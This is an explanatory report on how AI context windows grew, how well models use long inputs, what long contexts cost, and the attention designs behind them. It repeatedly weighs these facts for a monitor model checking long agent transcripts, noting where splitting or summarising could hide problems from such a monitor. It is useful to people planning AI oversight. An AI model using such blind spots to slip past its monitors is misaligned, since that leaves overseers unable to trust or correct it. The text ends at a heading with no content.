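The best-known estimate of the trend, from Epoch AI, is that the longest context windows grew by a factor of 30 a year between mid-2023 and June 2025, when the data end. Epoch's researchers took the context windows of 123 models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the release dates from their own database. They selected every model whose window was among the ten longest on the day of its release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date. Repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data gave a 90% interval of 10 to 50 for the yearly growth factor. The R² is 0.76, meaning that release date accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of window size.

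Epoch AI's table marks 38 of the 123 models as having context windows among the ten longest. Fitting a line to those 38 reproduces the R² of 0.76 and gives a growth rate of about 26 times a year, so the published 30 appears to be rounded. The table can also be used to test how much the result depends on which models are included and when the line starts.

| Models in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
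| All 38 | 26 times |
| Without the seven early models of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 17 times |
| Without the first ten models, so starting on 22 November 2023 | 33 times |
| Only models from 23 May 2024 onwards | 3.4 times |
| The same, without Llama 4 Scout | 1.3 times |

The first ten models in the data automatically rank among the ten with the longest windows to date. Llama 2 therefore counts as a leading model with a window of 4,000 tokens, although Claude 2 had come out a week earlier with 100,000. Seven short windows at the start of the trend line make its slope steeper. Without them, the growth rate falls to 17-fold a year.

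A later start date can raise or lower the estimate. Starting in late November 2023 gives a steeper slope than the full data, because most of the early models then have 32,000-token windows and the windows of one and two million tokens arrive only six months later. Starting once those Gemini windows are in the table leaves little growth to measure, most of it from a single model. The fit for this last year includes only 13 models, so 3.4 is a rough figure, but it is well below Epoch AI's interval. Kai Williams, writing in Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), also places the slowdown after Gemini 1.5 Pro.

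In Epoch AI's data, the longest window on the market rose from 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to ten million in April 2025, growing about 14-fold a year. Anthropic had offered 100,000 tokens since 11 May 2023, six days before the first model in the table came out, and counting from that date lowers the rate to 11-fold. Thirty-fold a year therefore fairly describes how the broader group of leading models caught up with and then passed Claude, but it overstates how fast the longest window grew.

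Rickard arrived at a far slower rate in 2023 by following only OpenAI's models. He wrote that their windows had doubled every year, on average, for five years, and compared this to Moore's law about transistor counts, but the "law" he then stated has windows doubling every two years. Neither rate matches his own list, which runs from 512 tokens in 2018 to 128,000 in 2023, a 250-fold increase, or about a tripling each year. Yearly doubling is close to the growth up to the first GPT-4, when the window grew 16-fold in five years. It then grew another 16-fold in less than eight months, from March to November 2023.

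The choice of growth rate soon made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo had a context window of 128,000 tokens in November 2023. Doubling every year from there would have led to about 340,000 tokens by April 2025, while growth of 30 times a year would have led to about 16 million. Llama 4 Scout's ten million was fairly close to the higher figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released the same spring, had a million each, about three times the lower figure and a sixteenth of the higher one.

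## 2023 to 2026: How much of a long input models can use

Since 2023 researchers have built increasingly hard tests of how well models use a long input, often because models already scored almost perfectly on the earlier ones. In September 2026 OpenAI's best model scored close to full marks on a difficult retrieval test with inputs of up to a million tokens. There is far less evidence that models can reason well over texts of that length.

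### From one hidden sentence to whole documents

Needle in a Haystack, which Kamradt published in 2023, is the simplest of these tests. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects and asks a question that the sentence answers. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the long text consists of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The hidden sentence says that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week, and the tester asks what the best writing advice from that classmate was. The question repeats most of the sentence's words, so a model can answer by matching them.

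In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a factual question and up to 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 got about 76% of the questions right when the useful passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. It scored 56% with no passages, so having the answer in the tenth passage didn't help. This effect has since weakened, at least for easy retrieval. When Chroma placed its hidden sentence at 11 different positions in 2025, position made no notable difference.

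RULER, a benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, has 13 tasks, some of which require the model to combine information from several places in the text. In one, lines such as "A = 17", "B = A" and "C = B" are scattered through a long document, and the model has to list every variable equal to 17. The question mentions neither B nor C, so the model has to follow the chain. The researchers set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of a small Llama 2 model at 4,000 tokens. They tested 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half passed at 32,000. GPT-4 Turbo passed at up to 64,000 tokens, half its window.

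Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, adds distractors that closely resemble the right answer. For example, a user might ask for eight different poems about otters during a long conversation, then ask for the third one again at the end. The model has to reproduce that poem. All eight match the description, so the model also has to keep track of their order. Easier versions have two or four matching passages.

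Fiction.liveBench tests whether models understand stories. For example, Anna might hide a letter from her brother in chapter 2, and the housekeeper might show it to him in chapter 20. To say what the brother knows at the end, a model has to recognise that the second scene changes the situation set up in the first.

The tests closest to office work use several real documents, or very long ones. AA-LCR, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of documents that average roughly 100,000 tokens. In a question of this type, a model might get a company's annual reports for three years and have to identify the year in which research spending grew faster than sales. It would need to find six figures, calculate four growth rates and compare them. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words, including reports, conversations and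 codebases. Human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original study, scored 57.7%. Random guessing would score 25%.

### Finding a fact and using it

A model can score perfectly on the first kind of test and still do poorly on the last. In the annual-reports example, a model that finds any one figure 95% of the time will find all six only 74% of the time, if its errors are independent. It can then still get the arithmetic wrong. The question in a test with one hidden sentence also specifies what to look for, whereas a reader of the annual reports first has to work out which figures matter.

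Even a single fact becomes harder to find when the question uses different words. NoLiMa, another 2025 test, hides a sentence about Yuki, who lives next to the Kiasma museum, and asks which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. (As Chroma points out, 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this sort, so the test measures knowledge as well as retrieval.)

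Better retrieval wouldn't solve the whole problem. Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that models did worse on longer inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant text. Part of the loss remained when the added material was only blank space.

### The same task in a longer text

Tests with longer inputs often set harder tasks too, which makes it difficult to tell whether length caused a drop in performance. Graphwalks, a test in which a model traces links through a network, uses bigger networks for longer inputs, so the model has more to trace as well as more to read. Chroma avoided this problem in most of its experiments by keeping the question and the relevant text fixed and changing only the amount of other text around them. The company makes a database that AI applications use to search text, so it has a commercial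 interest in showing that long windows are no substitute for search. However, its code is public and its experiments are simple enough to repeat.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, the researchers wrote eight hidden sentences, some closer to its wording than others. They measured this closeness with software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and compared the lists. With short inputs, the better models could answer from each of the eight sentences. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for the sentences that were less similar to the question.

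Next the researchers added up to four distractors to an easy version of the task. One gave the best writing tip from a college professor, and another gave a tip from the right classmate, but one the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors had a larger effect than others, and these differences grew in longer texts. When they failed, Claude models tended to answer that the text didn't contain the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which is harder for someone relying on the output to notice.

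The surrounding text also affected performance. All 18 models did better when the researchers randomly shuffled the essays' sentences than when they left the essays intact. One might expect the reverse, since an out-of-place sentence should stand out in a coherent essay. Chroma does not explain what causes this effect or the general decline.

The most realistic experiment used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The researchers compared the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, with an extract of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Across the 306 questions, every model did much better with the extract. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out how many days passed between a user attending a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. With the full history, it replied that the chats didn't include the dates, although they did.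 Letting models reason before they answered improved their scores on both versions, but they still did better with the extract.

Chroma's simplest task, which required no search, was to copy a list of up to 10,000 repetitions of one word with a single variation, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". All the models made more errors as the list grew, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. Because the output grew along with the input, the errors may come from writing long outputs as much as from reading long inputs.

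### Epoch AI's 80% accuracy length

Epoch AI condensed results from two tests into one number per model, the input length at which it would still answer 80% of questions correctly. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each model, fit a straight line to its accuracy against the logarithm of input length, separately for Fiction.liveBench and for the version of MRCR with two matching passages.
2. Find the length at which each line crosses 80%, and discard models for which it is under 50 tokens.
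3. Average the two lengths. For a model with data from only one test, estimate the other length from the relationship between the tests.

A small difference in accuracy can make a large difference to the input length at which a model falls to a given score. If a model scores 90% at 1,000 tokens and loses five percentage points each time the input becomes ten times longer, it falls to 80% at 100,000 tokens. A model that starts at 85% and declines at the same rate falls to 80% at 10,000 tokens, a tenth of the length.

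| Model | Release | Window | 80% accuracy length | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,500 | 1.3% |
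| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout has ten times the window of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its 80% accuracy length is about 1,900 times shorter. That length, 464 tokens, means that Scout's accuracy on these tests is below 80% on all but the shortest inputs, not that it stops working beyond that point. A slow decline from 78% could produce the same figure. Reasoning seems to matter more than the size of the window. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, both did far better than GPT-4.1, though their windows are a fifth the size. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 twice. In the second entry, which apparently allows 8,000 tokens for reasoning, its 80% accuracy length is about 10,600 tokens, four times as long as in the first.

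Epoch AI reports that the input length that top models can use rose more than 250-fold in nine months. That figure seems to describe a fitted trend line, because the best individual result rose only 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025. The trend line rises 3,000-fold a year, or about 260-fold over those 254 days. The 90% interval on the yearly rate runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Epoch AI attributes the width to the short period and the small number of models with six-digit lengths, of which there are four.

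The rate is even less certain than the interval suggests. As with Epoch AI's estimate for windows, the first ten models in the data count as leading ones by default, including one with a length of 57 tokens. Fitting a line to all 30 leading models gives a rate of about 2,900-fold a year, close to the published one. Leaving out the four models below 500 tokens lowers it to about 400-fold, while leaving out the first ten models raises it to about 200,000-fold. Individual measurements are noisy too. Epoch AI lists two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the version date 25 March 2025, one with a length of 122,500 tokens and the other with 13,600. The data support a large improvement in those nine months, but the yearly rate is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

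Epoch AI warns that many real tasks are probably harder than its two tests. Its results also depend heavily on its choice of the easiest MRCR setting. With eight matching passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's usable length drops to about 8,000 tokens. The 877,000-token figure is an average of two lengths, so one very long, extrapolated length can keep it high even if the other is much shorter.

### The leading models of late 2026

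The best model now has little trouble with the eight-passage test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, up from 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The length at which the best model scores above 80% has grown at least 60-fold since Gemini 2.5 Pro's result 15 months earlier, allowing for some differences between the versions of the test. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of processing long inputs.

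For retrieval, that seems right. But OpenAI reports the highest score from any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get a worse result. Other models can also score far lower. In May 2026, LLM Stats' leaderboard *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* had scores for eight models, with an average of 39% and a best of 93%, from Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't list input lengths, so these scores show how widely models differ but aren't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's.

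OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is unlikely to do much worse on the same test. OpenAI's September table has no Claude or Gemini results for long inputs, so assuming that Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 can do as well would be a guess. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks the Claude model first of 74 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a general measure that is a poor guide to performance on long inputs. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9 and 61.2 on the index but were more than 22 points apart on the longest MRCR inputs.

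The older limits on retrieval are out of date for at least one leading model. Chroma found that the same question gets harder in a longer text, but it tested models from 2025, and an MRCR score can't show whether the finding still holds for questions that need interpretation. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested newer models on other kinds of task, and both found that surrounding text still harms performance.

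### Long searches

When an agent searches the web, the results of failed searches stay in its context window along with the useful results. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four Chinese open models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models had up to 100 turns to answer difficult research questions. The researchers needed to see the models' reasoning, so they left out the leading closed models, whose developers usually encrypt it.

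They used a language model to sort the searches into four types by how they ended. The searching model either answered confidently, answered while noting in its reasoning that it had failed to confirm something, stated that it couldn't solve the problem, or ran out of room or turns without answering. The language model that did the sorting agreed with human experts in 98.7% of 300 cases.

As searches grew longer, models gave fewer confident answers and more often gave up or gave a low-confidence wrong answer, well before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches ended in one of these two ways. These endings were also common when GLM-4.7 failed questions it usually answered correctly on other attempts, so it sometimes stopped too early. Telling it to continue reduced the share of searches ending these ways only to 57.8%.

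Harder questions lead to longer searches, so a fall in accuracy with length is weak evidence that length itself is the cause. Xia and colleagues therefore labelled each step of GLM-4.7's searches according to whether the model was making progress. Searches were generally more likely to end in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer if they had more failed steps than others of similar length, or if they were longer than others with a similar share of failed steps. Both length and failed steps seem to contribute.

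The researchers then changed what was in the window. Whenever it reached 32,000 tokens, the model replaced the text with a summary and continued.

| GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp | Full history | Summary at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Gave up, or gave a doubtful wrong answer | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| Ended without an answer | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Confident wrong answer (the remainder) | 8.0% | 8.0% |
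| Average number of tool calls | 27.7 | 62.8 |

The model almost never gave up, but most of the searches it would previously have given up on still did not succeed. Correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, while searches that ended without an answer rose by almost 42 points. The model also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain comes from extra work. The result still shows that an agent can do better with less of its own history in its context, even when all of it would fit.

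### Answers that flip

A long input can also change a model's answers without changing its average score. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words in front of ordinary test questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. But on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most, the average drop was 19.7 percentage points, which was cancelled out by gains on other questions.

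The study measures this by asking each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it (twice for each of ten texts). If Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question *i*, the average change over *N* questions is (1/*N*)ΣΔᵢ. The instability is (1/*N*)Σ|Δᵢ|, the average size of the change regardless of direction. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on one question and rises from 50% to 80% on another, the average accuracy stays at 70%, but the instability is 30 percentage points. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the 10% of questions that fall most. Answers vary by chance even without extra text, so the researchers estimated how much instability chance alone would produce and subtracted it.

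| Model and test | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

The table gives percentage points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested without reasoning, and the figures above are its worst on any of the four tests. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. More text generally increased the effect, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also changed GPT-5.4's answers, so the problem isn't limited to invented words.

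Reasoning helped, as it did in Chroma's study. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The main experiments used little or no reasoning, so their results probably overstate the effect for a leading model at full effort. They may be a better guide to the cheap, fast settings a company would choose for reading large numbers of transcripts.

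A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted whether its answer would change, but not whether the new answer would be better or worse. The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and their lists of worst-affected questions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. A second model used as a monitor may therefore catch some of the first one's errors.

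## Mid-2025 to December 2026: Windows level off near one million tokens

OpenAI's largest context window hardly changed in the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, could take in 1,047,576 tokens, according to Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Input can fill at most 922,000 of those, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's model pages. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the period up to June 2025, a million tokens would have become more than 200 million over those 19 months.

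Other developers have settled near the same figure. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* states that Gemini 4 models can write answers of up to a million tokens, which implies a window of at least about that size, since a model normally keeps its own output in context as it writes. The Chinese open models DeepSeek-V4 and GLM 5.2 are also advertised with million-token windows. Google offered a window twice that size with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

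Most of the growth since mid-2025 came from models with smaller windows catching up. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million in August 2025, at first only for customers who had bought at least $400 of credit. OpenAI moved to a smaller window for a time, with 400,000 tokens for its main model of December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Many models still have windows below a million tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,000 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B. The largest windows among new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed at about a million tokens, in line with Kai Williams' 2025 forecast.

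### What developers charge for length

For much of this period, long requests cost more per token than short ones. Google charged double for Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts above 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic followed in August 2025 with higher prices for long prompts to Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI doubles the input price above 272,000 tokens and raises the output price by half. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) lists those multipliers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI kept them for GPT-6 Astra.

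| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $3.50 | 128,000 | $7 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | 200,000 | $2.50 |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 | 200,000 | $6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | 272,000 | $20 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 272,000 | $16 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | none | $3 |

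Anthropic was the first of the three to drop the surcharge. On 13 March 2026 it began charging the standard price across the full million-token window of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Willison noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 still cost more above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens respectively. Google has since followed Anthropic, and its price list for Gemini 4 has one rate per model, whatever the length.

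OpenAI's surcharge applies to the whole request, not just the part above the threshold. A request of 272,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra costs $2.18, and one more token raises the price to $4.35. Customers therefore have a strong reason to stay below the threshold, even though the window is almost four times as long as that.

The discount for cached text has grown. When Google introduced caching for Gemini in May 2024, it halved the price of repeated text but charged $4.50 per million tokens for every hour of storage. OpenAI priced cached input for GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the normal rate ($1 instead of $10 per million tokens). The cached rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, is a twentieth (40 cents instead of $8). Gemini 4 Neon has the same ratio, with cached text at 15 cents. Putting text into the cache costs extra. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep text for 30 minutes and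 $20 for 12 hours, and Google will charge $3.75 from 12 January 2027.

### The cost of reading 900,000 tokens

Suppose a company wants a model to check a 900,000-token transcript of an agent run. The transcript just fits into GPT-6.2 Astra's window, with 22,000 tokens left for instructions. Reading it costs $2.70 with Gemini 4 Neon, at $3 per million tokens, and $14.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, where the surcharge brings the rate to $16 per million.

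| Way of reading the transcript | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in one request | $2.70 | $14.40 |
| Once, at the half-price rate for work that can wait | $1.35 | $7.20 |
| Once, in four separate pieces of 225,000 tokens | $2.70 | $7.20 |
| Each further question, with the transcript in the cache | $0.14 | $0.72 |

The model's answer adds little to the cost, since ten thousand tokens of reasoning and conclusions would cost 15 cents with Neon and 60 cents with Astra. Splitting the transcript halves Astra's price, but then no single request covers the whole run, so the monitor could miss a problem that only becomes clear from comparing an early step with a late one.

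Caching saves money once the reviewer asks a second question. Caching the transcript for half an hour with GPT-6.2 Astra raises the cost of the first reading from $14.40 to $18, but lowers the input cost of each later question from $14.40 to 72 cents. Ten questions cost about $24 in input with caching and $144 without.

The agent that produced such a transcript would have cost far more to run, because it processes its context again at every call. Let each of *n* calls add *k* new tokens, at a price of *p* per token for new text and *c* for cached text. The total price of the input is

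*pkn* + *ckn*(*n* − 1)/2.

The first term is the cost of new text, and the second is the cost of old text that the model reads again. When cached text costs a twentieth of the normal price, the second term exceeds the first after 41 calls. An agent that makes 900 calls, adds 1,000 tokens in each, and never shortens its context ends with 900,000 tokens in its context but has processed 405 million in total. At Neon's December prices, the new text costs $2.70 and the cached text about $61. Without caching, the bill would be $1,216.

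If the agent replaces its context with a short summary after every 100 calls, the input for the same 900 calls costs about $9 with Neon, ignoring the summaries and everything the model writes. With GPT-6.2 Astra it costs about $27 instead of $324, because the agent also avoids the surcharge. Caching makes long contexts affordable, but at these prices keeping them short still saves a lot of money.

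### Why long contexts cost more to serve

A provider saves money by generating text for many users at once, because the chips read the model's parameters from memory once per step for the whole batch. *SnowballCost* (2026) explains that batching doesn't reduce reads of the KV cache, because each conversation has its own cache and the chips have to read them all.

The parameters of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB, so with 32 users in a batch, each user's share of the reading is about 4.4 GB per new token. The cache adds 2.7 GB per user at 8,192 tokens of context and 42 GB at 128,000 tokens, when the cost of a new token depends mostly on the cache. A larger batch would not help much then, because it reduces only the 4.4 GB share. In the tests behind *SnowballCost*, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64 multiplied the output by 42 when answers were about 2,000 tokens long, but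 the gain shrinks as answers grow.

Belcak and colleagues measured how the cost of generating a token rises with context length in three large open models, assuming an H100 rents for $3.85 an hour. A token generated with a context window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 times as much as one generated with 16,000 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. They point out that customers rarely see this increase, because most providers charge the same per token at any length. All of it occurs below the 272,000 tokens at which OpenAI's surcharge begins. If closed models behave similarly, customers with short requests are paying part of the cost of long ones, and a flat price such as Google's is weak evidence that long contexts have become cheap to provide.

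Newer chips have made long contexts faster to process, but larger savings have come from changing the models. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) compares three generations of Nvidia's graphics chips running three Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The newest chip was up to three times as fast as the oldest, but at a million tokens, handling the context still took up nearly all the running time on every chip.

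### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Longformer selected these by a fixed pattern, mostly the nearest neighbours. The newer designs select them by content, so a token can still attend to a much earlier one if it looks relevant.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open models of that name, describes a method called compressed sparse attention. It works roughly like this:

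1. The layer merges the keys and values of every *m* tokens into one entry, so that the cache holds only 1/*m* as many.
2. For each new token, a small component called an indexer gives every entry a quick score for how relevant it is likely to be.
3. The layer reads the entries with the highest scores, plus the unmerged keys and values of the most recent tokens.
4. It applies softmax and adds up the values as usual, but only over what it has read.

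Suppose, in round numbers, that each entry covers 4 tokens and the layer reads the best 1,000 entries plus the last 100 tokens. It then reads 1,100 items whether the context is one million tokens or two million. The indexer's work still grows, because it has to score 500,000 entries at two million tokens instead of 250,000 at one million. The computation for a whole text therefore still grows with the square of its length, but each score takes much less computation than a full comparison.

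DeepSeek combines this with a second kind of attention that merges many more tokens into each entry and then reads every entry. At 100 tokens per entry, a million tokens would become 10,000 entries. This gives the model a coarse view of the entire text in addition to a closer look at selected passages.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The estimates for the smaller V4-Flash are 10% and 7%. These savings add to earlier ones, since V3.2 already used an indexer to select tokens.

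*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further reductions. Several layers share one set of keys and values, and later layers reuse the selections of earlier ones, which reduces the indexers' computation. The model stores each number in the main cache in four bits, compared with 16 in the calculation for GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Most input tokens also pass through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, which supply the keys and values that the other 20 need. As a result, the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The saving on input suits a monitor, which reads far more than it writes.

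These methods can lose information. If the indexer gives a passage a low score, the layer can't use it, however important it was. Merging also blurs details that sit close together, such as two similar file names in one command. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most benchmarks before further training, and that V4-Pro at its highest effort beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of long inputs. So a model with sparse attention can be good at long inputs. But the V4 models also differ from V3.2 in training and in other parts of their design, so the comparison can't isolate any loss from sparse attention. A fair test would train the same model twice, once with sparse attention and once with full attention.

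Models with full attention can already fail to notice that text is missing, and selection doesn't fix this either. Willison describes AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues that gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, then asks what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, scored 95.4% on lists of numbers but 30.9% on changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle because they have nothing to attend to where text is missing. The models tested are now old, and the texts were fairly short. Still, a reviewer often needs to notice a missing step, such as a test the agent never ran, and an indexer that looks for relevant passages has no passage to find when the step never happened.

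### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache, which holds a key and a value for every token, with one fixed-size table of numbers per head. Each new token adds its value to the table in a pattern set by its key. The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by a query, which returns a mixture of the values whose keys resemble that query.

With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Its memory use and the work needed to update it are the same after a million tokens as after a hundred. But it can return exact values for at most 128 independent keys. Beyond that, the stored values start to interfere with one another, which makes the results less precise.

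Gated DeltaNet, the version used in several of Alibaba's Qwen models, makes better use of the limited space. To store a new value, the layer looks up what the table already returns for that key and writes only the difference. If an agent's notes give a port number as 8080 and later correct it to 9090, the new value can replace the old one instead of being added to it. A gate also fades old content to make room.

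Because a fixed table can't reproduce a long text exactly, developers mix the two kinds of layer. Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3 Coder Next have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, so only a quarter of their layers need a KV cache. With this mix, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B would need 82 GB of cache for a million tokens instead of 330 GB, and the fixed tables would add about 0.13 GB. The model can still look up an exact passage, but it has fewer full-attention layers to do it with.

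Other hybrids use sliding windows, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens. Gemma 4 31B combines layers that attend to the last 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to the whole context. In Step 3.7 Flash, three out of four layers attend only to the last 512 tokens. Of the five models that Belcak and colleagues ran on a small local computer, only MiniMax M2.7 has full attention in every layer, and it has the shortest context window.

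A hybrid model uses less computation on long contexts than a model with full attention in every layer, but still more than it uses on short ones. Qwen 3 Coder Next had the steepest increase of the three large models, sevenfold, although three quarters of its layers use linear attention. One likely reason is that it uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. A short context therefore takes very little computation, and the remaining full-attention layers soon account for most of the total as the context grows.

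### Why windows stopped at a million

A technical limit is the easiest explanation for the leveling off to rule out, because developers could build longer windows than they sold. In March 2024 Anthropic said all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it sold them with 200,000-token windows. By then Google had reached ten million tokens in internal tests.

Models' poor use of long inputs explained the plateau better in 2025 than it does now. In January of that year Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, said that every model seemed to get confused when given more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. In June a Hacker News user put the threshold at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5, in a comment that Willison identifies as the source of the term "context rot". There was little reason to pay for ten million tokens when models already struggled with a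 hundred thousand. But Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra has little trouble with retrieval, and OpenAI still kept the same window for its successor. Retrieval is therefore no longer the company's constraint, though reasoning over very long texts might be.

Serving cost fits the history better. It accounts for the surcharges, for Anthropic's decision to limit long requests to larger customers at first, and for Google's refusal to release a ten-million-token window. But it doesn't fully explain why windows stayed level in 2026. If cost were the only obstacle, one would expect windows to lengthen as costs fell. OpenAI cut the price of cached text by 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but kept the window the same size. Anthropic removed its surcharge and also stayed at a million tokens.

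That suggests customers gain more from cheaper tokens than from a longer window. The evidence on demand is indirect. A million tokens is enough for almost any single document. Belcak and colleagues estimate that *War and Peace* has about 753,000. Large codebases and collections of documents can be much longer, but software can search them and pass the relevant parts to the model. Agents are the most obvious source of demand for longer windows, but they can use compaction instead.

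The strongest evidence for that alternative comes from Belcak and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, web research, customer service and questions about long documents. They kept contexts short, commonly around 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, by compacting often. They left long documents in files and let the model read parts with a tool. Accuracy fell little or not at all. Performance on long software tasks did not collapse even when the model took only one action before its context was replaced.

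Cost and compaction together explain the plateau better than either does alone. A two-million-token window would have to make an agent noticeably better at its job to justify processing the extra tokens, and so far a short context with good notes seems to work about as well. Notes may not work as well for a monitor. An agent can record what its task requires, but a monitor has to look for something it can't describe in advance, and a summary may leave it out.

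### Savant, Fern and Protea

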